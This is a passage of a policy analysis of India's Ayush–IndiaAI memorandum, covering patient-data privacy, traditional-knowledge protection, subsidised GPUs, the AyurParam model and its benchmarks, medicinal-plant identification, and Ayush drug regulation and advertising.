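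Ayurvedic records can be more revealing than ordinary ones because they contain extra categories. If doctors assign each patient one of seven types of prakriti, the 800 combinations become 5,600, and the district average drops from 50 to about seven. Adding a traditional diagnosis to a conventional one can have the same effect. An outsider is less likely to know someone's prakriti than their age, but a relative or clinic employee might know it.

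A clinic's name can also help identify patients. The units that report to NAMASTE include clinics at the Supreme Court, on the President's estate and in Tihar jail. The published NAMASTE figures are state totals and do not identify anyone. A file of individual visits to the Supreme Court clinic could identify judges, because their ages are public.

The ministry may also share AI models, which need the same care. A model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, so one trained on identifiable records could leak a case history even if the records were never uploaded to AIKosh.

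The government is working on ways to let developers use data without giving them a copy. On 31 October 2026 MeitY's secretary launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture for AI training, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Its aims include protecting privacy, intellectual property and institutions' control of their data, according to webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). In earlier published designs for the architecture, a developer trains a model inside a sealed computing environment and never downloads the records. This would suit A-HMIS records better than putting them in a file on AIKosh, if Ayush institutions had the staff to operate it.

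### Data protection law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers digital data about people who can be identified from it. The Act should therefore not apply to properly anonymised records, but it generally still applies to coded ones. It does not define anonymisation or set a test for it, so each hospital has to judge whether its records qualify.

An organisation can use personal data only with consent or for a purpose that the Act allows without it, such as treating a medical emergency or providing certain government services. It must give notice when it asks for consent, keep the data secure, correct errors on request and report breaches to the people affected and to a new Data Protection Board. It can be fined up to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for failing to take reasonable security measures. The Act does not put health records in a special category with extra protection.

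The Act exempts research and statistics if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets standards in the rules. This exemption may help the ministry, because anonymising records involves processing personal data. It could also give the ministry less reason to ask patients for consent.

The government issued the rules in November 2025. Those creating the Data Protection Board applied at once, while the main duties, including consent, security and breach reporting, were to start 18 months later, in May 2027. On that timetable, these duties will not apply during about the first ten months of the memorandum. Older rules under the Information Technology Act treat medical records as sensitive, but they apply to companies and similar bodies, and it is not clear that they cover a state government's dispensary.

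MeitY told Parliament in March 2025 that AIKosh complied with the Information Technology Act and "the Data Protection Bill", which had become an Act 19 months earlier.

### Knowledge that belongs to communities

Anonymisation does not stop others from using a community's remedy once it appears in the data. Suppose a researcher records that healers in one forest village treat wounds with a particular leaf. Removing the healers' names protects their privacy, but a drug company can still read about the leaf. The village may even be worse off, because the names were its evidence of where the knowledge came from.

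The case of the Kani people of Kerala shows why that evidence matters. In 1987, Kani guides showed scientists from a botanical institute a forest fruit they ate to fight fatigue. The institute developed a herbal product from the plant, licensed it to a manufacturer and agreed to share half of the licence fee and royalties with the Kani. The arrangement had many problems, including arguments over who spoke for the Kani. But if the scientists had recorded only the plant and its effect, the institute would have had no record of whom to pay.

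Remedies already recorded in traditional medical books can still be patented by mistake. A patent is supposed to cover something new, but an examiner in Washington may have no way of knowing that a Sanskrit text described the same remedy centuries ago. In 1995 the US patent office granted a patent on using turmeric to heal wounds. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research challenged it with old texts and papers, and the office cancelled it two years later.

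Challenging patents one at a time is slow, so the council and the department that became the Ministry of Ayush began building the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library in 2001. Specialists put formulations from Ayurveda, Unani, Siddha and yoga texts into a standard form in English, French, German, Spanish and Japanese. Patent examiners can search the library's several hundred thousand entries by ingredient or use.

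The library is mostly closed to the public, although the books it draws on are not secret. Patent offices sign agreements that let them use it to examine applications and cite entries to applicants, but they may not share its contents with anyone else. In August 2022 the cabinet approved wider access, in phases, for paying subscribers, including companies and researchers. The council counts more than 300 patent applications that examiners refused, or that applicants withdrew or changed, after evidence from the library, though some would presumably have failed anyway.

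Nothing in the published terms of the memorandum suggests that the ministry plans to put the library on AIKosh as an open dataset. Doing so would immediately undo this arrangement.

In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted a treaty on patents, genetic resources and traditional knowledge. WIPO's joint brief on AI in traditional medicine covers the treaty. Under the treaty, a patent applicant whose invention is based on a genetic resource, such as a medicinal plant, must disclose the country it came from. If the invention is based on knowledge associated with such a resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided the knowledge. The treaty takes effect three months after 15 parties have joined.

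Disclosure helps others challenge a patent or ask for payment, but the treaty does not require anyone to share profits. It also applies only to patents, and a company that trained a model on Ayush recipes and sold access to it might never apply for one.

India's Biological Diversity Act of 2002 can require users of Indian plants, or of knowledge about them, to share the benefits. In 2018 a court in Uttarakhand held that this applied to Indian companies as well as foreign ones, in a case brought by Divya Pharmacy, an Ayurvedic manufacturer. Amendments in 2023 exempted Indian users of "codified traditional knowledge", which means knowledge from the authoritative Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani books listed in India's drug law, from much of the requirement. Foreign companies still need approval from the National Biodiversity Authority.

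The exemption treats a remedy in a listed book as belonging to no one in particular. That is reasonable for a text that physicians have copied for a thousand years, but less convincing when a forest community uses the same plant in the same way, because the book's author may have learned the remedy from people like them. Once an AI developer has combined the listed books with field notes in one dataset, it becomes difficult to tell which knowledge is exempt.

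### Open release or control

The case for open release is strongest for the classical books. They are already public, and a searchable text would let any patent examiner find an old recipe without signing an agreement. Scholars could correct mistranslations, and students at a small college would have the same material as a large company. Restricting the texts does little to stop a company from using them, since it can buy the printed editions and have them translated.

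Those who favour control point out that open access benefits some more than others, since a company with chemists and computers can search a thousand recipes for promising compounds, while a village that supplied one of the recipes cannot. Publishing a recipe might block a patent on the recipe itself, but not necessarily on a purified ingredient or a new combination. Release is also hard to reverse, because the ministry can delete a file from AIKosh but cannot remove its contents from copies or from models that developers have already trained.

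The argument for openness seems stronger for the listed books, because most of what control could protect is already in print. For unpublished manuscripts and remedies that researchers learned from healers, the argument for control is stronger. The ministry could use the restricted setting for this material, record where each remedy came from and ask the community before uploading anything. AIKosh lets the contributor approve downloads, and for most of this material that will be a government institute.

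## Subsidised computing and language models for Ayurveda

Subsidised computing is the most concrete benefit the memorandum offers Ayush institutions. They could use it to adapt a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to Ayurvedic texts. The BharatGen consortium has already adapted one, and its costs and test results suggest what an Ayush institute could expect.

### IndiaAI's shared GPUs

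Private companies own the GPUs and rent them out over the internet. In August 2024, IndiaAI invited cloud and data-centre companies to apply. Nineteen did, and ten passed the technical evaluation, according to MeitY (2025). According to NDTV, the tender sets a 36-month term for suppliers, with a possible extension. IndiaAI's computing portal opened in March 2025, so the first suppliers' terms may end in early 2028, a few months before the end of the memorandum's first two years.

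The mission's original target was 10,000 GPUs. Suppliers had offered 14,517 by March 2025, according to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) put the total at 34,333 in May and listed seven companies bidding to supply them, including Yotta, Sify and Netmagic. The latest official figures, from February 2026, are more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, which the Bureau put at nearly a third of the global average price. The service also has 1,050 TPUs, chips designed specifically for AI.

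Many of these chips have been idle. The portal had just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use, or about 40 per cent of the total, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). The think tank suggested that bureaucratic hurdles might be why.

### Applying and paying

IndiaAI accepts applications from researchers, teachers, students, startups, small businesses and government bodies, so most Ayush institutions fit at least one category. The detailed conditions are harder to meet. According to the Takshashila Institution, a researcher needs an h-index of at least five, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent citation record. IndiaAI also asks some applicants for experience in AI. An Ayurveda professor who meets the citation requirement but lacks that experience would probably need a partner from an engineering college.

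The ministry may be able to help with one document on IndiaAI's list, a letter from its chief executive or from an official of at least joint secretary rank. Kavita Jain, who signed the memorandum for the ministry, is a joint secretary.

Applicants submit a description of their project for approval. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) are approved automatically each month, and a committee reviews larger ones.

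IndiaAI takes the lowest bid for each type of chip as its price. These bids averaged ₹115 per GPU-hour in March 2025, and the government pays 40 per cent of the cost for eligible users. That would leave the user paying ₹69, so the ₹65 quoted in 2026 is presumably an average price after the subsidy. In May 2025 the lowest hourly bids for a single GPU ranged from ₹45 for an NVIDIA L4, a small chip, to ₹323 for a B200, a much more powerful one. An H100, which many developers use for training, cost ₹153, or about ₹92 after the subsidy.

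IndiaAI can cover the full computing cost for companies developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. For specialised applications, it covers 40 per cent and the user pays the rest. Both subsidies require project approval. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the total subsidy allocated at about ₹1,326 crore, roughly an eighth of the mission's five-year budget.

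### What a project would cost

The table shows what three projects would cost an Ayush institution at ₹65 per GPU-hour.

| Project | GPUs | Time | GPU-hours | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting a small model | 8 | 72 hours | 576 | ₹37,440 |
| Running a chatbot day and night | 8 | 1 year | 70,080 | about ₹46 lakh |
| Training a large model | 512 | 30 days | 368,640 | about ₹2.4 crore |

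The memorandum provides no money for any of them. A research institute could probably pay ₹37,440 out of an ordinary project grant, and the request would be small enough for automatic approval. Training a large model would require 74 times the automatic limit and cost ₹2.4 crore (24 million rupees), about 9 per cent of the ₹27 crore the ministry budgeted for its entire drug quality scheme in 2025–26. The ministry would have to take the money from something else, unless IndiaAI agreed to treat the project as a foundation model and pay for all of it.

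A college could more easily overlook the cost of running a chatbot. After adapting a model for ₹37,440, it could spend more than a hundred times as much on offering it to the public for a year. It could cut this cost by using fewer GPUs or switching them off at night, but the cost would recur every year, and a grant for a single project would not cover it.

Service-level agreements matter most for the expensive projects. In a separate government tender for AI services, MeitY's e-governance division (NeGD, 2025) calculated uptime monthly, excluding maintenance approved in advance, and required a live display of speed, billing and outages. A bidder for a Ministry of Steel contract cited government guidelines that require a cloud service to recover from a disaster within four hours and lose no more than two hours of data. If 512 GPUs stopped for four hours, the lost time would be worth about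 ₹1.33 lakh. An institute should find out beforehand whether it or the supplier would bear that loss.

### AyurParam

BharatGen's model, AyurParam, is small by current standards, with 2.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues made it by further training Param-1, a general model for Hindi and English (*AyurParam*, 2025).

The team first collected about 1,000 books and documents in Sanskrit, Hindi, Marathi and English, with about 150,000 pages and 54.5 million words in total. About 600 came from public archives such as Archive.org, and the rest came from institutional or government repositories. To stop easily found manuals from dominating, the team set quotas for each branch of Ayurveda, based on the university syllabus and the classical texts. It then dropped any work whose licence was unclear, so the training text was probably smaller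 than the full collection.

Most of the books were scans, which software converted into text. A much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, then wrote about 4.75 million questions and answers using only the information in each passage. About 900,000 were in exam formats such as multiple choice, and 1.51 million were conversations requiring several steps of reasoning.

Training on these questions took about two days on one machine with H100 chips. Such a machine normally has eight chips, so the training would have used about 384 GPU-hours, which cost about ₹25,000 at IndiaAI's average price or ₹35,000 at the H100 price of May 2025. The full cost was higher, because BharatGen also had to train Param-1, and generating millions of questions with a large model may have taken as much computing as the final training. An institute that started with a free model and ready-made questions could repeat the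 final training without these extra costs.

The IIT Bombay collection on AIKosh is less useful for this purpose than BharatGen's, which is about 36 times as large and entirely about Ayurveda. IIT Bombay's 30 textbooks cover several subjects. Some are about 18 centuries old, according to Digital Watch, so the collection may still be good for checking how well software reads old Sanskrit.

### How well the models score

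The main test of Ayurveda knowledge is BharatGen's BhashaBench-Ayur. *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) draws the test's questions from published exam papers, including recent entrance tests for postgraduate Ayurveda courses. There are 9,348 questions in English and 5,615 in Hindi. More than 98 per cent are multiple choice, and the rest involve filling a blank, matching two columns or judging whether a reason supports a statement. A language model labelled 53 per cent of all the questions easy and 5 per cent hard.

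General medicine has the most questions, with 3,134, followed by drugs and their preparation, with 2,972. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Overall (%) | English (%) | Hindi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.74 | 62.75 | 54.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.20 | 60.25 | 54.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.78 | 55.62 | 48.05 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base version | 47.53 | 50.70 | 42.26 |
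| AyurParam (2.9B) | 39.97 | 41.12 | 38.04 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 37.99 | 40.45 | 33.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 33.20 | 35.31 | 29.67 |

AyurParam outscored every other model of its size in these results. Gorugantu and colleagues also reported that it beat Gemma 2 27B, a model nine times larger. It did beat the instruction-tuned version, but the base version, which they left out, scored more than seven points higher than AyurParam. The general models at the top of the table scored far higher than AyurParam without special training in Ayurveda. One of them, Qwen3 235B, belongs to the same family as the model that wrote most of AyurParam's training questions.

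AyurParam's special training may have helped it more in Hindi than in English. Its score was three points lower in Hindi, while GPT-4o's was eight points lower. The smaller gap could matter to a clinic in Uttar Pradesh, though GPT-4o still scored well above AyurParam in Hindi.

These results don't show how much BharatGen's training improved the model. Devane and colleagues report exactly the same Ayurveda scores for the general model Param-1, in both languages, as Gorugantu and colleagues report for AyurParam. Devane and colleagues probably listed AyurParam under the name of its parent model, Param-1. If so, Param-1's own scores are missing.

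High scores also partly reflect knowledge that has little to do with Ayurveda. The base version of Gemma 2 27B answered 78 per cent of the questions on research and statistics correctly, but only 38 per cent of those on panchakarma (purification treatments) and rasayana (rejuvenation).

These results date from October 2025 and include none of the leading general models of late 2026. AI has improved so much since then that a current model would very likely score well above GPT-4o's 59.74 per cent. Some of the improvement might come from memorisation, because the exam papers are public and may be in the newer models' training data.

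BharatGen's newer general model, Param2, has 17 billion parameters and covers English and 22 Indian languages, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists tests of Param2 on Indian culture, reading and general knowledge, but none on Ayurveda. An Ayush institute that wanted its own model would do better to test a few current general models before paying to train one.

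### What a score measures

A score can measure whether a model reports a text's contents correctly, whether its answers match those of practitioners, or whether its advice helps patients. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Devane and colleagues included an example question about haritaki, a dried fruit common in Ayurvedic medicines, in their instructions to software for extracting questions from exam papers. It states that the *Charaka Samhita*, a classical text, counts haritaki among the best rejuvenating medicines, and asks which of the fruit's properties the word *tridoshahara* describes. The correct answer is that it balances all three doshas (the bodily principles vata, pitta and kapha). The other options are that it balances only vata, that it balances only pitta, or that it has no effect on kapha.

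A model can answer this correctly by translating the word, since *tri* means "three" and *hara* means "removing". That answer would match the text and, presumably, the view of the teachers who set such exams. But nobody had to give haritaki to a patient to write the question or mark the answer, and the correct answer would stay the same even if a trial showed that the fruit did nothing for digestion.

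The difference could be dangerous in some subjects. Ayurveda students also learn to prepare medicines from mercury and other metals. A model could get full marks for describing such a preparation exactly as the text does, but a patient who followed its answer could be poisoned.

Gorugantu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested AyurParam only on exam questions and did not ask practitioners to judge its advice. They also say that it has no specific safeguards against harmful answers and does not factor in a patient's history or reasons to avoid a medicine. They intended it for research and education, a narrower purpose than the "clinical guidance" in its AIKosh description.

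### Newer tests

The best recent evidence on how language models handle an Ayush system concerns Tibetan medicine, or Sowa-Rigpa. For *TreeProbe* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote 4,719 questions in Tibetan about 467 diseases and used them to test six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5 did best, averaging 60.55 per cent. When the researchers showed the models one worked example first, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best, with 65.90 per cent. GPT-5.4 got 91 per cent of the lifestyle advice questions right but only 31 per cent of the diagnosis questions, not much better than guessing.

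Each multiple-choice question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. A Tibetan medicine expert wrote one of the wrong answers. The other two are what doctors of Chinese medicine and of conventional medicine would conclude from the same symptoms. A model's mistakes therefore show whether it confused two Tibetan ideas or switched to another medical system, and the researchers found that models often switched.

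This counts as a mistake if the aim is to teach Tibetan medicine, but it might not be one for a patient, because the conventional answer that loses the mark could lead to effective treatment. A similar test for Ayurveda would be a useful addition to BhashaBench-Ayur, as long as nobody treated a high score as proof of safety.

*Dhara Bench* (2026) tests whether software can find the right passage in a collection of Indian works that includes two Ayurvedic classics, the *Caraka Saṃhitā* (also spelled *Charaka Samhita*) and the *Aṣṭāṅga Hṛdayam*. A chatbot's answers are easier to check when it shows its source. But the collection is in English, and some of it was translated by machine, so even the right passage may be a poor translation of the Sanskrit.

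Tests on real cases come closer to practice. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) compared language models with physicians on 60 cases drawn from a collection of 349 outpatient cases. Such a comparison can show whether models reason as physicians do, but researchers have to follow patients after treatment to find out whether they benefit. Such follow-up is rare even in conventional medicine. The same paper cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were randomised trials that followed patients. No published trial appears to have followed patients treated with the help of an Ayurveda model.

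### Training practitioners

The memorandum lists capacity building among its areas but announces no courses. The main existing effort is an agreement to prepare teachers and students for AI. According to the Ministry of Ayush, the agreement is between the National Commission for Indian System of Medicine and the Birla Institute in Pilani (BITS Pilani), and the two also plan to develop teaching methods together.

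The commission is a good partner for this because it could make a course compulsory in the colleges it regulates. But the agreement leaves out yoga and naturopathy, as well as homoeopaths, who are 47 per cent of registered Ayush practitioners.

A new course would also take years to affect clinical practice. Ayurveda students who began in 2027 would finish their degree and internship in about 2032. Practitioners already registered would need short courses, perhaps through the ministry's Ayurgyan scheme.

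Few Ayurvedic doctors need to learn how to train a model. They would benefit more from learning to compare an AI answer with the text it cites, recognise when the text itself is a poor guide, and record what happened to the patient. A doctor who could do this would use a chatbot more safely and could also help to test one.

### The scarcest input

Computing is the most readily available input, at least for small projects. More than half of IndiaAI's GPUs were idle in early 2026, and BharatGen's final training run would have cost about ₹25,000. An Ayurveda college is more likely to have trouble qualifying for access or finding someone who knows how to use the GPUs.

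Digitised text is scarcer, especially for Siddha and Unani. BharatGen found 54.5 million words on Ayurveda before the memorandum, but its collection has no books in Tamil, the main language of Siddha, or in Urdu, Arabic or Persian, the languages of much Unani literature. The ministry could help by digitising more works in these languages and clarifying the licences of its own publications, since BharatGen had to leave out texts whose status was unclear.

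Expert checking is the scarcest of the three. Practitioners reviewed questions from 50 to 300 pages of each of ten BharatGen books, at most 2 per cent of the collection. They also checked some doubtful answers and some from high-risk subjects such as surgery. If one person spent a minute on each of the 4.75 million questions, checking them all would take about 79,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work. A 1 per cent sample would take nearly 800 hours and, at an assumed ₹500 an hour, cost about ₹4 lakh, 16 times as much as the final training run.

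BharatGen used a language model to check whether doubtful answers matched their passages, and stronger models could now do this better. But finding out what practitioners agree on still requires asking them, and they may not agree. Zhang and colleagues had five experts judge every question and kept it only if at least four made the same judgement.

India has enough Ayush practitioners to do this, but somebody has to pay them and give them time away from their patients. The memorandum makes GPU-hours cheaper for Ayush institutions, which could already afford them for small projects, but it doesn't fund the practitioners' time.

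## AI for medicinal plants and drug regulation

In medicinal plants and drug administration, two of the memorandum's four areas, people can answer many questions without knowing whether an Ayush remedy works. A botanist can say which species a leaf came from, a laboratory can measure the lead in a tablet, and an official can look up a manufacturer's licence. AI tools for these tasks are therefore easier to test than a chatbot that gives treatment advice.

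### Identifying a plant from a photograph

Ayurvedic manufacturers buy much of their raw material from traders and forest collectors, who sometimes confuse similar plants. An image classifier could help a buyer catch the mistake. Many classifiers use a convolutional neural network, which works in three steps:

1. The software shrinks the photograph to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and records the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. This produces 150,528 numbers.
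2. Small filters pass over these numbers. The first filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones combine those patterns into features such as veins or a toothed margin.
3. The last layer produces a score for each species. The software raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities. For three species with scores of 4, 2 and 1, these are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

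During training, the software compares its probabilities with the species a botanist named, then adjusts the filters to give that species a higher probability. Developers test the classifier on photographs they did not use in training.

*Identification of Traditional Medicinal Plant Leaves Using an effective Deep Learning model* (Chetia, Kalita and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a network of this kind at Gauhati University in Assam. The researchers used two existing collections of Indian medicinal leaves and one of their own, and reported accuracies above 98 per cent. One collection, MED117, has tens of thousands of images of 117 species, mostly from Assam.

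Such scores are weak evidence of how well a classifier would work in a forest. Collections like these mostly show single leaves, often against a plain background, while a field photograph may include shadows, insect damage, several overlapping plants or a leaf too young to have its adult shape. If developers divide the images at random, pictures of the same leaf can also end up in both the training and test sets and inflate the scores.

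The drop in accuracy can be large. In 2016, Sharada Mohanty, David Hughes and Marcel Salathé trained a classifier to recognise crop diseases from leaf photographs. It scored 99 per cent on held-back images from the same collection, but only about 31 per cent on images from other sources.

A basic classifier also cannot indicate that a plant is outside the set of species it was trained on. Its probabilities always add up to 100 per cent across those species, so it will match even a roadside weed to one of them. *A novel approach to navigate the taxonomic hierarchy* (2025) tries to solve this by assigning an unknown plant to a broader group, such as its family. On species missing from its training data, the model identified the right family less than half the time.

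The National Medicinal Plants Board could photograph the same species in several regions and seasons, with a botanist confirming each plant's identity. Developers could then test a classifier on photographs from regions not in its training data. The ministry could also share the photographs on AIKosh. *Statistical Machine Learning for Medicinal Plant Leaves Classification* (2026) is a small precedent, with its leaf images, measurements and labels released in MedLEA, a free software package.

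### Dried roots and powders

Factories often buy bark, roots or powder, which lack the features a leaf classifier uses. For example, traders sometimes sell the bark of the false ashoka tree as true ashoka, and an ordinary photograph is little help in telling the two apart once the bark is ground. A microscope can still show characteristic cells in a powder.

A laboratory can identify a plant more reliably by reading a short stretch of its DNA and comparing it with reference samples. This works on many dried plants, but heat and processing can destroy the DNA in an extract. Chemists can instead separate the extract's compounds and compare the pattern with that of an authentic sample. AI could help match the patterns, but a person would still have to run the laboratory test.

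A herbal product can contain the right species but the wrong part of the plant. In 2026 India's food regulator barred ashwagandha leaves from food products in any form, according to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Synapse Newsletter April to June 2026* (2026). Ayurvedic medicines traditionally use the root. Leaves and roots of one plant have the same DNA, so a DNA test could not detect leaf powder in a root product. A chemical test might detect it, because the two parts contain different amounts of some compounds.

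### How Ayush drugs get a licence

Drug regulation, which the memorandum calls "drug administration", includes licensing, quality testing, advertising rules and side-effect monitoring. India regulates Ayush and conventional drugs under the same law, the Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940, but requires different evidence for each.

| | Classical Ayurveda, Siddha or Unani drug | Proprietary Ayurveda, Siddha or Unani drug | New conventional drug |
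|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A recipe from an authoritative book | A new combination of ingredients from those books | A drug not yet approved in India |
| Who decides | State licensing authority | State licensing authority | Central regulator, before a manufacturing licence |
| Evidence of effectiveness | Published literature | Literature and sometimes a pilot study | Normally clinical trials |

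For classical drugs, Rule 158B lists both a safety study and proof of effectiveness as "Not Required", as published by the legal database Indian Kanoon. Yet the government told the Rajya Sabha in 2025 that "proof of safety & effectiveness" is mandatory for manufacturers. The two statements are compatible only if a drug's inclusion in an old book counts as proof. Homoeopathic drugs have separate licensing rules.

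States have also disagreed about the rule. According to Medical Dialogues, the ministry told them that the rule does not mention clinical trials for Ayurveda, Siddha or Unani drugs, but that a pilot study may be needed to support a claimed use. A maker's claim about a proprietary product may therefore rest on a small study or none.

The government changed several other rules in mid-2026. Corpseed's *AYUSH Drugs Eleventh Amendment Rules 2026 introduce new compliance requirements* (2026) reports that manufacturing licences no longer expire and that inspectors are to choose which factories to visit based on risk. A model could help rank the factories using past test failures and complaints if states pooled those records.

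The most useful change for computing may be a uniform product code that will identify the state, the licence, the product and the year of approval. Software could use the code to connect a side-effect report to the exact product and its laboratory results. Two companies' versions of the same classical medicine are otherwise easy to mix up. But manufacturers have two years to print the code on labels, and that deadline falls at about the time the memorandum's first term ends.

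### Heavy metals and liver injury

The best-known tests for heavy metals come from the United States. In 2004 Robert Saper and colleagues found lead, mercury or arsenic in 14 of 70 Ayurvedic products from South Asia sold in Boston shops. In 2008 they tested 193 products sold online and found at least one of the metals in about 21 per cent. The figure was 41 per cent for rasa shastra medicines, which combine herbs with metals or minerals, and 17 per cent for the rest. Products made in the United States were no cleaner than those from India. The samples are old and came from foreign sellers, so they can't be used to estimate how many products in Indian pharmacies contain these metals today.

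Makers of rasa shastra medicines say they add metals deliberately and make them safe by repeated heating and grinding. A laboratory can measure the mercury in a tablet, but testing whether the treatment makes it safe also requires toxicity studies. In 2006 the government began requiring heavy-metal tests on exported herbal medicines. The 2026 rules add separate production areas, product recalls and health checks for workers who make metal-based medicines, according to Lexplosion's *Drugs (Eleventh Amendment) Rules, 2026 revise product identification* (2026). Existing factories have until 31 July 2029 to comply.

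Liver injury can occur even without contamination. During the pandemic, many Indians took giloy, a climbing plant that the ministry had promoted for immunity. Doctors in Mumbai reported six patients with liver injury in 2021, and a later study described 43 patients from 13 hospitals. The ministry replied to the Mumbai report that the doctors had not analysed the plant and might have mistaken a related species for giloy. The objection is fair, and a DNA test of a leftover sample could settle it in each case.

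In 2023, Cyriac Abby Philips and colleagues described eight Indian patients who had taken products containing ashwagandha and no other herb. Three of them, who already had liver disease, died. Chemical analysis found no adulteration. Case reports can reveal a danger but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people took the herb without harm.

In March 2026, Rajesh Kotecha, the ministry's secretary, said it had recorded more than 3,000 side effects since 2018, none of them fatal and most gone within a day or two (ThePrint's *65,000 misleading ads flagged, 3,000 adverse drug reactions recorded since 2018* (2026)). The three deaths may never have been reported to the ministry's monitoring system, or its staff may not have attributed them to the herb.

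### Side-effect reports

The monitoring system has a national centre, five intermediary centres and 99 peripheral ones, according to Medical Dialogues. On 30 May 2025 the ministry added an online portal, Ayush Suraksha, where practitioners and the public can report side effects and misleading advertisements. *आयुष सुरक्षा पोर्टल का कार्य-निष्पादन* (2026), the ministry's reply to Parliament, gives the totals up to January 2026.

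| Who reported | Advertisements | Suspected side effects |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 53 | 0 |
| National centre, Delhi | 46 | 0 |
| Ayurveda centre, Jamnagar | 810 | 57 |
| Ayurveda centre, Jaipur | 4,763 | 63 |
| Homoeopathy centre, Kolkata | 288 | 0 |
| Unani centre, Bengaluru | 2,030 | 49 |
| Siddha centre, Chennai | 1,080 | 24 |
| Total | 9,070 | 193 |

That is about 24 side-effect reports a month. The health ministry's equivalent programme received 20,734 in June 2026, including follow-ups, according to the Indian Pharmacopoeia Commission's *ADRs Reporting Status June-2026* (2026). Ayush medicines may well cause fewer side effects, but that can hardly explain a more than 800-fold difference. About half of people in the government's 2022–23 household survey had used an Ayush system in the previous year.

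Patients may not connect an illness with a herb they consider natural, or may not mention the herb to a doctor. Someone with jaundice may also go to a conventional hospital, where staff would probably report the case to the health ministry's programme, if at all. The zero for homoeopathy could mean that its very dilute remedies are harmless or that nobody reported the harm.

AI could help turn a doctor's notes into a complete report, translate it, find duplicates and recognise different names for the same herb. It could also search for warning signs, though the usual calculation needs no AI. For example, if 10 of the 193 reports concerned one herb, and four of those described liver injury compared with nine of the other 183, liver injury would make up 40 per cent of the herb's reports and about 5 per cent of the rest, a ratio of about eight.

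Analysts often look for at least three cases and a ratio of at least two. If two of the four patients had actually taken a different plant, the herb would have only two cases and drop off the list. With so few reports, one or two mistakes can create or hide a warning, however good the software. More reports from hospitals that treat liver disease would help more than a better model.

The ministry's reply describes a dashboard and data analysis on the portal but does not mention AI. *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine* (2025), a WHO and ITU brief that the ministry helped fund, called the use of AI in traditional medicine "mostly unexplored".

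### Advertising rules and the Patanjali case

A 1954 law forbids advertisements that claim a drug can cure any of more than 50 diseases, including cancer and diabetes. In 2018 the government added Rule 170, which required makers of Ayurveda, Siddha and Unani medicines to get a state's approval before advertising them.

The rule became part of a Supreme Court case between the Indian Medical Association and Patanjali Ayurved, a large company co-founded by the yoga teacher Baba Ramdev. The association complained that Patanjali's advertisements were misleading and disparaged conventional medicine. The court temporarily banned the advertisements and began contempt proceedings against the company's promoters. It closed the proceedings after they apologised.

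On 1 July 2024, while the case was still open, the Ministry of Ayush deleted Rule 170. The court suspended the change that August, but a different pair of judges closed the case a year later and let the deletion take effect, according to Bar and Bench's *Misleading medical ads case*. A lawyer who wanted to keep the rule argued that a false promise could delay treatment until a disease was incurable. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta replied for the government that other laws already prohibited false claims. Justice B.V. Nagarathna said courts could not revive a rule that the government had removed.

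Verdictum reported that the judges also asked why the rule had singled out Ayurveda when conventional medicine had no such restriction. That is true of medicines sold without a prescription, but manufacturers already need central approval to advertise prescription drugs. In October 2026, the health ministry proposed extending this requirement to pharmacies and wholesalers (IANS's *Health Ministry proposes tighter curbs on advertising of prescription drugs* (2026)).

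Ayush companies can now advertise without a state's prior approval, but the 1954 law still applies. Opponents may challenge the deletion of the approval requirement in a High Court. In May 2026, Maharashtra's drug regulator raided 12 Ayurvedic businesses and seized stock worth ₹73.24 lakh (about 7.3 million rupees), according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra FDA launches massive crackdown on misleading medicine advertisements across state*. Much of the stock came from Divya Pharmacy, which makes Patanjali's medicines.

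Divya argued that printing a medicine's intended uses on its carton was a long-standing industry practice and did not by itself break the 1954 law. According to Bar and Bench's *State assures Bombay High Court it will halt raids on Patanjali*, the state told the Bombay High Court on 10 June that it would stop the raids until the central government set a national policy on labels and advertising.

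### Finding illegal advertisements with AI

Current language models can read text, images and speech in the major Indian languages, so they could search for advertisements that promise to cure a listed disease. It is unsettled whether a list of uses printed on a carton is an advertisement, and if officials disagree, developers have no agreed answers to test the software against.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose software checked a million advertisements, 10,000 of them illegal, and caught 95 per cent of the illegal ones but also flagged 2 per cent of the legal ones. It would flag 9,500 illegal advertisements and 19,800 legal ones. Officials would have 29,300 to check, more than three times as many as the portal received in its first eight months.

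Finding advertisements is already easier than acting on them. Kotecha said the ministry had flagged more than 65,000 since 2018 and had largely managed those in print but not those in electronic media. Since November 2025 the head of the national monitoring centre has had the power to send online platforms notices about unlawful material, but action against the advertisers still depends on the states.

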